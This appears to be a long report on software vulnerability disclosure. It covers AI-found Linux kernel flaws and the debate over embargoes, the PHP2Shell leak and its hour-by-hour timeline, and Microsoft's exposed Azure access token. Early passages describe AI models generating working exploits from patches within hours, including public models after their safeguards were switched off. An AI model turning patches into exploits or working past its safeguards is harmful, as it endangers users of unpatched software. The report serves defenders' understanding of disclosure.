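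Anthropic's Mythos model produced its first proof of concept for Windows in 31 minutes, and the slowest of its eight full exploits took 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The Stack's *Anthropic warns LLMs can crank out N-day exploits cheap and fast* reports that each cost less than $2,000 in computing, for work that would take experts weeks. The Stack credits the model with exploits for 18 of the 21 Windows flaws, but Axios describes those 18 as crashes, which fits better with Anthropic's count of eight full exploits. Microsoft had judged exploitation less likely or unlikely for 14 of the flaws.

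Mythos failed to produce a full exploit for more than half of the patches, but an attacker who studies a month's patches may need only one success. The attacker also doesn't need access to Mythos, because Anthropic found that its public models could build exploits too, though fewer, after it switched off their safeguards. Newer models would presumably do better on both tests.

Could developers slow this down by writing vaguer messages? Willy Tarreau, one of the kernel's developers, removes unneeded details from commit messages for this reason. Pu and colleagues sorted their cases by what the message revealed:

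| What the commit message revealed | Flaws reproduced |
|---|---|
| No sign that the old code had a problem that anyone could trigger | 6 of 13 |
| A problem, without the steps to trigger it | 44 of 79 |
| A problem and the steps to trigger it | 6 of 8 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the first and last groups are so small that it could be chance. Jeff Kaufman tried something similar with the Dirty Frag fix in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026). Three AI models immediately identified it as a security fix when given the whole commit, but when given only the changed code, one rated this as certain, one as likely and one as unlikely. Kaufman ran each test once and warned readers not to make much of the comparison. Vaguer commit messages may delay attackers somewhat, but the agent still reproduced nearly half of the flaws whose messages mentioned no problem.

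Getting a fix onto users' machines takes far longer than any of this. Pu and colleagues cite research showing that a kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach the distributions, and sometimes more than half a year. Users then take more time to install it. In 2014, almost two months after Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, was disclosed, 3% of the encrypted sites among the web's million most popular were still vulnerable, according to research cited in *CyberBinGym* (2026).

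### Is a flaw found with AI still a secret?

A debate about embargoes was already under way on oss-security when Kim sent the first report. Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large open-source projects, had started it on 28 April. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw found with AI, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Other maintainers supplied evidence for the assumption. Lang (2026), of Red Hat, reported that independent groups using AI were sending in the same flaws within the embargo period. Greg KH (2026) wrote in the same thread that duplicate reports of kernel flaws were arriving within the few days needed to merge a fix. Tarreau (2026) went further, arguing that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while everyone waits.

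On 6 May Torvalds proposed a rule that the kernel treat any security bug found with ordinary AI tools as public. Tarreau replied that the reasoning was "only 99.9% true", because he had used such tools to find bugs that nobody else had found. He said that success depended a lot on how a person worked with the tool, and even more on luck. Zijlstra (2026), in *Documentation*, suggested a compromise in which people could post a program that only crashes the kernel but should keep a full exploit private.

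The kernel's developers merged new instructions on 15 May, according to *Linux Kernel Adds Documentation For What Qualifies As A Security Bug* (Larabel, 2026). As they stood in September, the instructions told anyone who had found a bug using AI to treat it as public, on the grounds that several researchers often find such bugs on the same day. They were stricter than Zijlstra about code, in that the finder was not to post even a program that triggers the bug. The finder was only to mention that such a program existed, so that maintainers could ask for it privately.

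Secrecy was only part of the reason for the rule. In an announcement quoted by GamingOnLinux (2026), Torvalds complained that duplicate reports had made the private security list almost unmanageable because people spent all their time forwarding messages or explaining that a bug was already fixed. Stanley had described how the same overload caused accidents that broke embargoes early. A public report lets later finders see that the bug is already known and lets more people help fix it. These are good arguments for the rule even if many of the bugs would have stayed secret.

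It is hard to say how many would have. The maintainers who report duplicates are well placed to notice them, but they give no counts. They are also more likely to notice a flaw reported twice than one that only one person ever finds. Duplicates also predate AI. *Rants of a deranged squirrel* describes a Windows flaw from 2009 that at least six researchers found independently.

Chen's report came only nine hours after Kim's, but AI may have had little to do with it. Copy Fail had just drawn attention to that area of the kernel. The Record reported that Theori had also found further flaws there and was keeping them private. Some apparent rediscoveries may not be independent. When a group called V12 published an exploit for a later variant of Dirty Frag, a participant on oss-security wrote, in a message quoted by Obenour (2026) in *Linux kernel*, that they suspected the group had drawn on another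 researcher's public post.

The repeated runs in *Patch-to-PoC* give a rough idea of how often the same tool produces the same result. The second run solved 45 of the 56 cases that the first had solved, or 80%. But both runs had the fix to work from. Someone searching the whole kernel without knowing where the flaw is would presumably repeat another person's success much less often. The same caution applies to a test by the security company Aisle, which Rants of a deranged squirrel quotes. Eight small, cheap models all recognised a flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system, but Aisle had first picked out the relevant code for them.

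So the claim that every flaw found with AI is already public goes too far, though it may be a sensible working assumption for popular software that many people are scanning with the same tools. The best length for an embargo depends on how quickly others find the flaw. Suppose, to invent a figure, that there is a 2% chance each day that someone else finds it. The chance that nobody has done so is 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% after five days, 0.98¹⁴ ≈ 75% after fourteen and 0.98⁹⁰ ≈ 16% after ninety. If the daily chance were instead high enough for half of all flaws to have a second finder within three days, only about 4% would last fourteen days without one. Nobody in the debate offered a measured rate. A second finder may also do no harm. Chen, for example, reported the flaw and helped to fix it.

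Kaufman favours very short embargoes that get shorter over time, partly because AI can also speed up the repair. Long embargoes, in Kaufman's view, make a flaw seem less urgent and limit who can work on it. The kernel's limits of seven and fourteen days come close to this. They are easier to defend than the usual ninety days because they start once a fix exists and allow time only for testing and coordinating large releases.

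Supporters of longer coordination can point to how slowly patches spread. An embargo can give distributions the time they need to build and test updates, but it doesn't shorten users' own delay in installing them after release. Stanley also passed on three arguments from colleagues who wanted to keep embargoes. Two concerned the risk that AI services would leak what developers typed into them. The third was that AI searches are slow and expensive, so saying that somebody else could find a flaw with AI only means that anyone can find any flaw with enough time and money. This argument has some force for flaws that take a long search to find, but it is much weaker once a fix is public, when a few dollars may be enough to trigger the flaw.

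The Dirty Frag embargo would have failed at any of these lengths, because the proposed fixes were public before it began. Kim could have warned the distributions when the fixes first appeared on netdev, giving them about a week. They might then have had to redo some work, since Chen's version replaced the first one on 4 May. The developers could instead have reviewed the fix in private, but the result might have been worse. Public review did not prevent mistakes either. On 13 May Solar Designer (2026), in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*, forwarded an analysis in which Kim found that the published fix had accidentally opened the way to another flaw.

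## PHP2Shell, 2026: a leak before the fix was released

PHP is a programming language that web servers use to build pages. WordPress and the software behind Wikipedia depend on it, as do about 69% of websites with an identifiable server language, according to a count cited in Hacktron's *Which Models Can Exploit PHP2Shell?*. In August 2026 security researchers told PHP's developers about two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a web server without logging in. Unlike the Linux developers in the Dirty Frag case, who had worked on their fix in public, PHP's developers prepared theirs in private for ten weeks and planned to release it on 22 October. The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, and over the next day information came out in pieces from people who had heard the news second-hand, the firm that had found the flaws, and a company that had received the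 fix early.

### A weakness known since 2024

PHP limits how much memory each request to a website may use. When a request exceeds the limit, PHP abruptly stops processing it, cleans up and moves on to the next. *php2shell*, the web host OVHcloud's account of its response, traces both flaws to this abrupt stop. In CVE-2026-109618, PHP stops with its internal data only partly set up, then cleans up that data as if it were complete. In CVE-2026-109619, remnants of the interrupted request survive, and PHP may use them while handling the next visitor's request. Under the right conditions, an attacker can exploit these flaws to read passwords and keys from the server's memory or run programs on the server.

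The first signs appeared in 2024, when the security company Quarkslab carried out PHP's first outside audit in years. ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) summarises a post of 21 October 2026 in which the PHP Foundation, the non-profit that supports the language, explained what happened next. A researcher had noticed a memory exhaustion problem, and the security team worked on several possible fixes. But the team feared releasing a wrong one and had many other duties, so the work stopped and started for months. According to Cyprus Mail's *Websites down worldwide as critical cyber-security update issued* (2026), the Foundation wrote that people had theorised about the danger but "no concrete vectors were found", and that other problems with a clear impact had overshadowed it. The Foundation called the delay a structural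 failure.

The Foundation's executive director, Elizabeth Barron, was its only full-time employee and worked with 14 mostly part-time contractors, according to The Straits Times' *PHP Foundation ‘under-funded’ with only 1 full-time staff member, director says*. The fix was also hard to design because it had to remain compatible with third-party PHP extensions, as Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains. OVHcloud warned its customers that, after the fix, a script that exceeds its memory limit stops immediately, without running any shutdown routines that programmers may have written for that situation.

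In 2024 the developers had to weigh the risk of breaking working websites against a danger that nobody had shown to be real. Waiting was understandable, but it relied on an estimate of attackers' skill that went out of date. Sagi Tzadik, of the security company Wiz, told WIRED that the bug had gone unaddressed because no attacker could use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*.

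### Ten weeks of private repair

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that the security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 at the Foundation's request. Calif worked under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives researchers access to its models to look for flaws in open-source software. Tom's Hardware dates the discovery to 11 August. But according to Calif's timeline, in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), its researcher Ryan Austin found several routes of attack on 1 August and reported the first flaw on 11 August. Calif sent PHP a working demonstration on 14 August, and PHP confirmed it the next day.

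OpenAI's researchers also reported the same root cause on 11 August. Wiz found a flaw on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. So within two weeks of Calif's first report, three teams had told PHP about a weakness that nobody had known how to exploit since 2024. Calif and OpenAI belonged to the same programme, and all three teams had access to OpenAI's models, so their findings were not fully independent. Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and gave it much of the credit. Still, an attacker with similar tools could plausibly have found the flaws that autumn.

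OpenAI contrasted two years of human effort with two weeks of research using AI. Austin was more reserved, saying that the work had needed no special models, only widely available tools. Daniel Card, a security consultant, stressed in an interview for ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) that a person had decided where to look, building on the earlier bug. If Austin and Card are right, the discovery took more human skill than OpenAI's contrast implies, but other skilled people could have made it with the same public tools.

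From 11 August the repair was the Foundation's top priority. It required major changes to PHP's engine, and OpenAI attributed the length of the work to this complexity. The developers also had to deal with a second report from Calif on 21 August and more routes of attack that OpenAI reported on 18 September. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026) quotes the Foundation's recollection that they eventually worked through weekends and around the clock.

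The release was planned for 72 days after the first report, less than the customary 90. The leak came in the last two days, after PHP had sent the patches to Linux distributions and other suppliers. No one has shown that it resulted from an independent discovery.

### The final days by the hour

Most of the times listed below come from the Foundation's account, which Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) and Fastly's *PHP2Shell* both relay. Fastly, which delivers and filters web traffic for other companies, adds observations from its own network. The Amazon entry comes from *php2shell PHP Flaw* (2026), by the web host hosting.com. The entry for Cloudflare, a competitor of Fastly, comes from EconoTimes' *Cloudflare Enabled PHP Firewall Protections Before Oct. 21 Fixes* (2026).

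| Time (UTC) | Event | What outsiders could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers receive an attempted attack | Nothing at the time |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The CVE numbers spread on forums and social media | PHP has two serious flaws |
| 19:30 | PHP gives advance notice and moves the release from 22 to 21 October | The flaws are real and critical |
| About 20:00 | Calif posts a demonstration video by mistake, then deletes it | Someone has a working exploit |
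| About 23:00 | Advice on mitigation, meant for a few infrastructure providers, may leak | Possibly which features to study |
| 21 October, 03:02 | Cloudflare switches on filtering rules | Possibly which requests are dangerous |
| 03:59 | Fastly sees the first scanning tool named after PHP2Shell | Nothing about the flaws themselves |
| 07:41 | Chainguard publishes software that contains the fix | Where the flaws lie, after some analysis |
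| 13:34 | The security advisories appear on GitHub | A full explanation |
| 14:00 | PHP releases the fix | Everything |

The CVE numbers included no technical details, and some of the information circulating with them was wrong, including the release time and the severity score (10.0 instead of 9.2). But people learned from them that PHP was worth searching for flaws. Ondřej Surý, who prepares PHP packages for Debian and Ubuntu, said in The Indian Express' *Who keeps the internet running* that people then started using AI to look for the flaws, so keeping to the original schedule was no longer safe.

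PHP responded within five hours. It brought the release forward by one day to get the fix out quickly while leaving distributors some time to prepare. Its notice gave the number of flaws, their severity and the new release time, but not what the flaws were or which versions they affected, according to Help Net Security's *A critical PHP security release is coming today* (2026). The notice confirmed the rumour, but it also corrected the false details and gave administrators 18 hours to find their PHP servers and arrange updates.

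PHP also reserved the right to release sooner if details became public or attackers began exploiting the flaws. It kept to 14:00 even after the video, the first scanning tools and Chainguard's publication. A release at 07:41 would have come at 03:41 in New York, when few administrators there were awake, and some distributors might not have been ready. But waiting gave anyone able to study Chainguard's version six more hours in which most users could not get the fix. The decision was close, and the lack of any confirmed break-in during those hours makes waiting look better in hindsight.

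### How the embargo terms got lost

One of the first people to post the CVE numbers was a self-employed consultant who uses the name petecooper on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. PHP normally publishes security fixes on a four-week cycle, and the consultant wanted to alert people who follow that cycle that something urgent was coming. In an apology reported in Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, petecooper took full responsibility but said, "My contact had told me there was no embargo". That contact had heard the same from a contact of her own.

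So the news had passed through at least two people before it reached the consultant, and along the way someone had replaced the embargo condition with a false assurance that there was no embargo. That gave the consultant less reason to ask about one than if nobody had mentioned it. The consultant had never agreed to any embargo, although Tom's Hardware wrote that the post was among the first to break the non-disclosure agreement. Whoever first passed the news outside the group bears more of the blame, and nobody has publicly identified that person. Other people were leaking the same information, so the secret would probably have come out that day without the consultant.

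The terms of an embargo are most likely to get lost when they are separate from the news, for instance in an email that only the first recipient read. A sender can put the release time and the restriction in the same sentence as the CVE number, or use a Traffic Light Protocol label, but neither helps if the next person retells the news from memory. The consultant could also have written to PHP's security team before posting. CVE numbers for an unreleased fix, with no public description of the flaws, are a fairly good sign that somebody is withholding it.

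Software might help with the formal part of this. Syed and Khan (2026), in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure*, propose a system in which a person approves each message about a flaw for a particular audience, and any change of audience needs a new approval. In a test on cases they constructed, the system rejected all 650 improper requests, but it let 25 through when they removed the audience check. A system like this could stop an organisation from sending a notice to the wrong list, but Syed and Khan accept that people who legitimately received the notice could still leak it, which they might do just by mentioning it to a friend.

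### The video that Calif deleted

Calif had kept the flaws secret for ten weeks. Then, about half an hour after PHP's advance notice, it accidentally published a video of its proof of concept working against several targets. PHP had already moved the release date, so the video can't have caused the change, although some accounts conflate the two events.

The video revealed more than the CVE numbers because it proved that somebody could exploit the flaws. That is useful to anyone deciding whether to spend the night searching PHP's code, because many serious-sounding flaws turn out to be unusable in practice, and PHP's own developers had thought this one might be. According to Mynavi News, the Foundation believed that copies of the video encouraged people to investigate the method of attack.

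Calif removed the video, but copies were already spreading on social media. The deletion may have slightly reduced the number of viewers, but anyone who had seen the video could still repeat its main point in one sentence, without a copy. That made the video harder to recall than Sangfor's PrintNightmare exploit, since an attacker who had only heard about the exploit still needed the code. But the video was less dangerous, because an attacker who had seen it still had to find the flaws.

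Fastly saw the first tool named after PHP2Shell about eight hours after the video and thirteen hours after the CVE numbers appeared. It declined to speculate about what had prompted any particular tool. The video may have prompted people to build the tools, but the timing also fits several other explanations, including PHP's own notice and the mitigation advice that may have leaked at about 23:00.

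That advice could have been more revealing than the video. PHP later published a list of partial mitigations in its *News Archive* (2026), and the one for one of the flaws is to switch off a specific feature. If the advice sent to infrastructure providers was similar, anyone who saw it would have known which part of PHP to read first. It is not known whether the advice reached anyone hostile.

### Chainguard's early release

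Chainguard supplies software images, which are packages containing a program and whatever else it needs to run. Like other distributors, it had received the PHP patches in advance. It published images with the fix at 07:41 UTC on 21 October, six hours and nineteen minutes early.

The images contained compiled programs, but PHP's old source code was public, which would have made patch diffing easier. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while most users were still waiting for it. It accused Chainguard of acting unilaterally and disregarding weeks of coordination.

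Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, defended the release on LinkedIn. According to Tom's Hardware, he said he made the decision after talking to several other researchers, published the fix for everyone, not only customers, and notified the group immediately afterwards. A later Tom's Hardware article calls the early release an accident, which contradicts Lorenc's account of a deliberate choice.

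The decision had some justification. By 07:41 the existence of the flaws had been public for more than sixteen hours, copies of Calif's video were circulating and scanning had begun. A supplier that had a working fix and believed attacks were imminent would have found it hard to leave its users exposed. Chainguard also made the images available to everyone, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted an advantage for paying customers.

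But most sites get PHP from a Linux distribution or a web host, and few administrators could have moved a live site to another company's images in six hours. The release therefore protected few sites and gave people attacking the rest something to study. If Lorenc thought waiting until 14:00 was too dangerous, it would have been better to ask PHP to release early for everybody, which PHP had said it might do. Lorenc told the group only after publishing, when it could no longer object or prepare.

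Anthropic's tests of Mythos suggest that an attacker could have used the six hours, since even the model's slowest Windows exploit took less time. PHP2Shell is awkward to use, however. When Hacktron, a security company, gave five AI models a working exploit and asked them to adapt it to a copy of the software behind Wikipedia, Claude Mythos 5.1 needed 3 hours 28 minutes, GPT-5.6 Sol needed 6 hours 10 minutes, and three openly available models failed. An attacker starting from Chainguard's images would first have had to find the flaws and write the exploit. There is no public evidence that anyone did so in time. The first scanning tools can't have come from the images, because Fastly saw those tools hours before the images appeared.

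### Filtering rules as a form of disclosure

Cloudflare handles traffic for a very large number of websites and can block dangerous requests before they reach a site's server. It turned on rules against PHP2Shell by default, including for non-paying customers. EconoTimes reports that this happened at 03:02 UTC, eleven hours before the release, but The Vanguard USA cites a Cloudflare statement that the protection went live about nine hours before disclosure. The rules may have reached customers in stages, or one of the figures may be wrong.

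Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that an early rule of this kind is itself a disclosure. It criticises an unnamed vendor for imposing a "blanket mitigation" before the agreed time, and Cloudflare's rules fit that description. Anyone can send varied requests to a site behind the filter, see which ones are blocked, and infer what the rule detects, much as they could infer a flaw from a patch. A patch has to be downloaded and analysed, whereas each request to a filtered site gets an immediate result. The filter also never covers every site, so attackers can use what they learn against servers without it.

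This argument is correct in principle, but how much a rule reveals depends on the rule and the flaw. Fastly's technical post explains that a PHP2Shell attack has no fixed text for a filter to match, because the attacker has to make a request fail at a precise moment. Someone testing Cloudflare's filter might have learned which kinds of request it treated as suspicious, but would still have been some way from knowing how to take over a server. They would also have had to notice the new rule before the release, and Cloudflare (2026) published its post about the rules only just before then, at 13:56 UTC. People who were already testing the network might have spotted the change sooner.

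Cloudflare's main defence is that it acted after seeing traffic aimed at the flaws, as EconoTimes reports. If an attacker already knew where to look, keeping quiet protected nobody from that attacker, and the sites behind Cloudflare had no patch to install. Fastly saw no tools named after PHP2Shell until 03:59, but that doesn't rule out earlier attacks, because a careful attacker would be unlikely to put the name in the traffic. Cloudflare's choice seems easier to defend than Chainguard's, because it protected many more sites and revealed less. But Cloudflare also made that choice for sites outside its network, exposing them to part of the risk without protecting them.

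Akamai, another competitor, blamed a wider race among people who knew about the flaws early to be the first to confirm or reproduce them. It said providers should use the advance notice to have their defences ready at the moment of release. All three companies sell protection against web attacks, so none of them is neutral about when it should be switched on.

A provider can also watch for attacks without blocking them. OVHcloud says it ran attack detection from PHP's advance notice onwards. If a filter only records suspicious requests and lets them through, outsiders learn nothing by testing it. The sites stay vulnerable, but the provider finds out whether attacks have begun, which it needs to know to decide whether to block them.

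### Was anyone attacked before the release?

Amazon's report of an attempt on 17 October is the hardest piece of evidence to fit into the timeline, because the attempt came three days before the first known leak. It reached a honeypot, a decoy server set up to attract attacks, so it shows that somebody tried something but not that anyone broke into a real site. Syed and Khan note that Amazon was unsure whether such attempts succeeded on real systems.

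An attacker could have found the flaws independently, as three research teams had in August. Somebody under the embargo could have leaked them earlier than anyone realised, or tested an exploit carelessly. Amazon may also have misidentified the request. Fastly had to separate PHP2Shell traffic from two similar campaigns running at the same time. Mistakes are also more likely when a flaw has no fixed text to match.

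Other organisations gave apparently conflicting accounts:

- CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had observed no exploitation when it published its advisory on 21 October.
- PHP's security team had not seen a working exploit in public use when it released the fix, according to EconoTimes.
- Cloudflare counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement.
- Amazon described the flaws on 21 October as "now being broadly exploited in the wild", in a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA.
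- Barron told Reuters two days later that the Foundation had no evidence of hackers managing to exploit the flaws before disclosure.

Most of the conflict disappears if "exploitation" sometimes means an attempt and sometimes a success. Cloudflare and Amazon were observing incoming traffic, while Barron was talking about successful attacks. Thousands of attempts could have led to no known successes, especially if the attackers' tools did not work.

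Accounts also differ on whether a usable exploit was public by then. Akamai criticises an independent researcher for publishing a proof of concept before the release, and ITPro writes that PHP issued the update after a working exploit had appeared online. But Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* describes the exploits that circulated before the fix as non-functional. Root.cz's account fits better with the lack of confirmed break-ins and the difficulty of adapting even a good exploit. The evidence suggests that people were trying to attack PHP servers before 14:00 on 21 October, perhaps since the 17th. Nobody appears to have shown that any of them succeeded, though successful attackers may have gone unnoticed.

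### Attempts and shutdowns after the release

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, reported tens of thousands of attempts in the first 45 minutes after disclosure, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions after that, according to Hindustan Times' *Ondřej Surý* (2026). These figures are rough, but they imply that the rate rose at least thirteenfold when PHP published the fix as planned, from under 1,000 an hour during the leak (fewer than 10,000 attempts in ten hours) to more than 13,000 an hour (at least 10,000 in 45 minutes). The leaks gave attackers a head start and defenders a day less to prepare, but most of the attempts followed the official release and would presumably have followed it on 22 October as well.

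Many of the attempts were not attacks. Between the appearance of the first named tool and midday on 22 October, Fastly stored about 250,000 requests from tools with PHP2Shell in their names, sent from roughly 3,200 addresses. About a third of these requests were labelled as defensive, for example as an authorised check for exposed servers. The true share might be lower, because an attacker could use the same label. It might also be higher, because organisations that tested their own servers may not have labelled the tests.

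The US National Security Agency advised organisations that could not update immediately to take their systems offline, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave similar advice. Many followed this advice. According to The Vanguard USA, a minister told the British parliament that 32 government services had gone offline, largely as a precaution while staff installed updates. Government sites in Germany and Finland also went down, as did services run by Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the Wikimedia Foundation. Australia's signals agency took down the website that carried its own guidance on the flaws. For most of these organisations, the shutdown was probably the only harm that PHP2Shell caused. Shutting down was still reasonable that day, because nobody knew how soon a reliable exploit would appear.

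Patching was slow because so many sites used old software. Nearly 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, according to Tom's Hardware, and almost 8% ran 5.x versions. PHP's official releases covered only versions 8.2 to 8.5. For 7.4 to 8.1, the project published source code that people could use to build their own fix. Surý made packages for versions as old as 5.6, and OVHcloud wrote fixes for the eight versions it offered that had no official fix. Hosts like OVHcloud could protect millions of sites without their owners doing anything, but people running their own old servers had to find a fix or upgrade.

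The number of servers that remained vulnerable is hard to establish. Censys, a company that scans the internet, first counted about 45.7 million vulnerable PHP installations out of 119 million, and later about 29 million. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reported on 19 November, citing Censys, that more than half of over 50 million exposed servers were still unpatched. Akamai mentions much lower estimates, from two million to more than five million exposed hosts, depending on who was counting.

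The Censys counts are uncertain partly because they rely on the version number a server reports, and 62% of PHP servers report none. The remaining 38% of 119 million is about 45 million, very close to the first count of vulnerable installations. That count may therefore include little more than the servers that reported a version. Many administrators switched off version reporting after the disclosure, so some of the apparent fall to 29 million could come from servers whose owners hid the version without patching. The count could also be too high, because a patched old version may keep its old number.

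### The confirmed break-ins

The first confirmed successful attack was on decoy servers belonging to the security researcher Adel Karimi. The attackers extracted data from the server's memory and used it to run a command. A second expert, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. The server ran Apache with the mod_php component, the setup PHP had considered most at risk.

About three weeks after the release, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on Palo Alto firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. Cybernews reported on 19 November that the security company Dream had identified dozens of compromised firewalls, and that hackers with suspected links to China had breached a US government-affiliated network. Tom's Hardware describes a campaign, possibly the one Cybernews reported, that combined PHP2Shell with Fragnesia, the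 Linux flaw that emerged after Dirty Frag, to take full control of 25 servers. These numbers are small compared with the millions of attempts, but a breach of a government network can matter more than thousands of defaced websites.

Hacktron offers a convincing reason for the gap. Attackers can exploit the flaws reliably, but they have to adapt the exploit to each target, which takes considerable skill from a person or an AI system. They also need to know the exact version and build of PHP on the server, according to Tom's Hardware. The security company BitSight had found no ready-made exploit package for sale on criminal forums by 29 October. Hacktron also guesses that stolen website data is hard to turn into money, and that the AI models capable of adapting the exploit come from companies that vet and monitor their users. If the guess about AI models is right, unpatched servers will become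 easier targets as openly available models improve.

Two days after the release, PHP warned users about a related flaw, CVE-2026-115560, for which it had no patch yet. This time it told everyone at once which setting to switch off and promised the full advisory with its next regular release, due on 19 November. PHP had already recommended the same change on 21 October, so the warning gave attackers little new information, and the flaw affected only sites with an unusual configuration.

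## Access keys left in public: the Microsoft AI research exposure, 2023

A leaked access key is easier to deal with than a leaked exploit, because its owner can revoke it without waiting for anyone to install a patch. In June 2023, Microsoft revoked a key two days after the security company Wiz reported that Microsoft AI researchers had published it in a link to 38 terabytes of internal files. The link had been on GitHub for almost three years. Revoking the key shut out everyone who had the link, but could not recover any files people had already downloaded.

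### One link to a whole storage account

The team gave away AI models for image recognition through a GitHub project called robust-models-transfer. The project's instructions included an address for downloading the models from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The address contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, a string of characters that gives anyone who has it access to otherwise private storage. Whoever creates a token chooses what it opens, what visitors can do there and when it expires. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the team could have limited the token to the model files but set it to open the entire storage account.

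The account also held backups of two employees' computers, in which Wiz found passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) stated that the incident exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. The second claim is hard to assess because Microsoft did not say whether the passwords and keys still worked. They may well have expired, since both employees had left the company by the time Microsoft published its statement.

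The token also let visitors change and delete files. The models were in a format that can contain code, which runs when someone loads the file. An attacker could have replaced a model with a harmful version and run code on the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's project. Neither company reported any sign that this had happened.

### Why nobody closed it sooner

The team first posted the token on 20 July 2020 and set it to expire on 5 October 2021, which would have ended the exposure in less than fifteen months. But on 6 October someone extended the expiry date to October 2051, presumably because the downloads had stopped working.

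Microsoft's administrators had little chance of noticing the token. Tokens of this type are created on the user's own computer, Azure keeps no record of them, and the storage account still appears private. Microsoft's system for scanning all its public projects for exposed secrets did find the link, but Microsoft wrongly dismissed the finding as a false positive. It later said that it had fixed the cause.

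Wiz found the link while scanning the internet for badly configured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the token on 24 June, put a new one in the project on 7 July and finished its investigation on 16 August. The two companies told the public in September, almost three months after the old link stopped working.

Wiz had used the link to look inside the account and find out what was exposed. In comments published by Trend Micro, a security company that investigated a similar problem, Microsoft said that using a token to reach other people's data breaks the rules of its reward programme, and that researchers can report a suspicious token without trying it. The rule protects the privacy of employees whose messages are in the files, but it also makes a report less persuasive, which matters when the company has already dismissed one warning. A finder can often still demonstrate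 the problem without opening anything, because the address shows the token's permissions and expiry date.

### How cancelling the link worked

A SAS token consists of terms and a signature. The terms might allow the holder to read and change everything in the account until October 2051. The signature is a code computed from those terms and a secret account key. When someone uses the address, Azure repeats the computation with the current account key and opens the storage only if the result matches the token's signature. If a visitor edits the terms, for example to extend the expiry date, the signature no longer matches.

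Wiz explains that the only way to cancel one of these tokens is to replace the account key. Azure then computes a different signature, so the old address fails for everyone, including people who had copied it. The disabled address stayed on the project's page for another thirteen days, which did no harm. If Microsoft had deleted the address from the page but left the account key alone, everyone with a copy could have kept using it until 2051.

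Replacing the key also cancels every other token signed with it, including those that colleagues and partners legitimately use, so an owner who doesn't know how many such tokens exist has a reason to hesitate. For sharing outside the organisation, Wiz recommends a different type of token, which is tied to a policy on the server and can be cancelled separately. Microsoft recommends that tokens last an hour or less, but such a token would have expired too soon for an address printed in public instructions. Wiz also suggests a separate storage account for public files, which fits this case better because a mistake in the token's settings would then have exposed only files that the team meant to share.

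Cancelling the token did not affect copies of the files, so anyone who had downloaded the backups still had the messages and passwords in them. Microsoft could make the passwords useless only by changing each one, and it had no way to revoke the messages.

It is not known whether anyone besides Wiz took the files. Azure keeps detailed records of who uses a token only if the account's owner has paid to turn on logging. Otherwise, according to Wiz, it keeps summary figures for up to 93 days. The link was public for 1,069 days, so those figures would have covered less than a tenth of that time. Microsoft's description of the incident does not mention what records the company had or whether they showed other visitors.

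### Why deleting a key isn't enough

Owners do not always cancel a leaked key, even after a warning. In 2025 an employee of the AI company xAI left a key on GitHub that opened at least 60 private AI models, some of them apparently trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. KrebsOnSecurity's *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs* (2025) reports that GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked secrets, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team told GitGuardian to report the leak through xAI's bug bounty programme, and a few hours later the project disappeared from GitHub. Anyone who had already copied the key could still use it unless xAI also cancelled it.

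Deleted material survives on GitHub because Git, the program underneath it, keeps every saved version of a project. When a developer deletes a file, earlier versions still contain it, and anyone who clones the project normally gets the whole history. The owner can rewrite the history to leave out the version with the key, but this doesn't change other people's clones. GitHub may also keep the old version for a while and show it to anyone who knows its identifier, and a fork can keep it available for longer.

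Other copies may exist outside GitHub. As with the PrintNightmare exploit, a search engine may still hold the page in its cache, and web archives keep old pages on purpose. An AI assistant that answers questions from a search index can repeat text from a project even after its owner makes it private, if the index still includes the public version.

Developers also copy secrets into finished software without noticing. Some recent leaks involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which asks for permission before it runs most commands. If the user chose not to be asked again, it could save the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The file was supposed to stay on the developer's computer, but many developers accidentally uploaded it to GitHub. GitGuardian also found 613 secrets from such files in public software images on the download service Docker Hub,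 according to Infobae's *El asistente de programación de Anthropic dejó contraseñas y claves* (2026). One key appeared in 559 versions of a single image, and deleting the settings file from GitHub does not remove the key from those versions.

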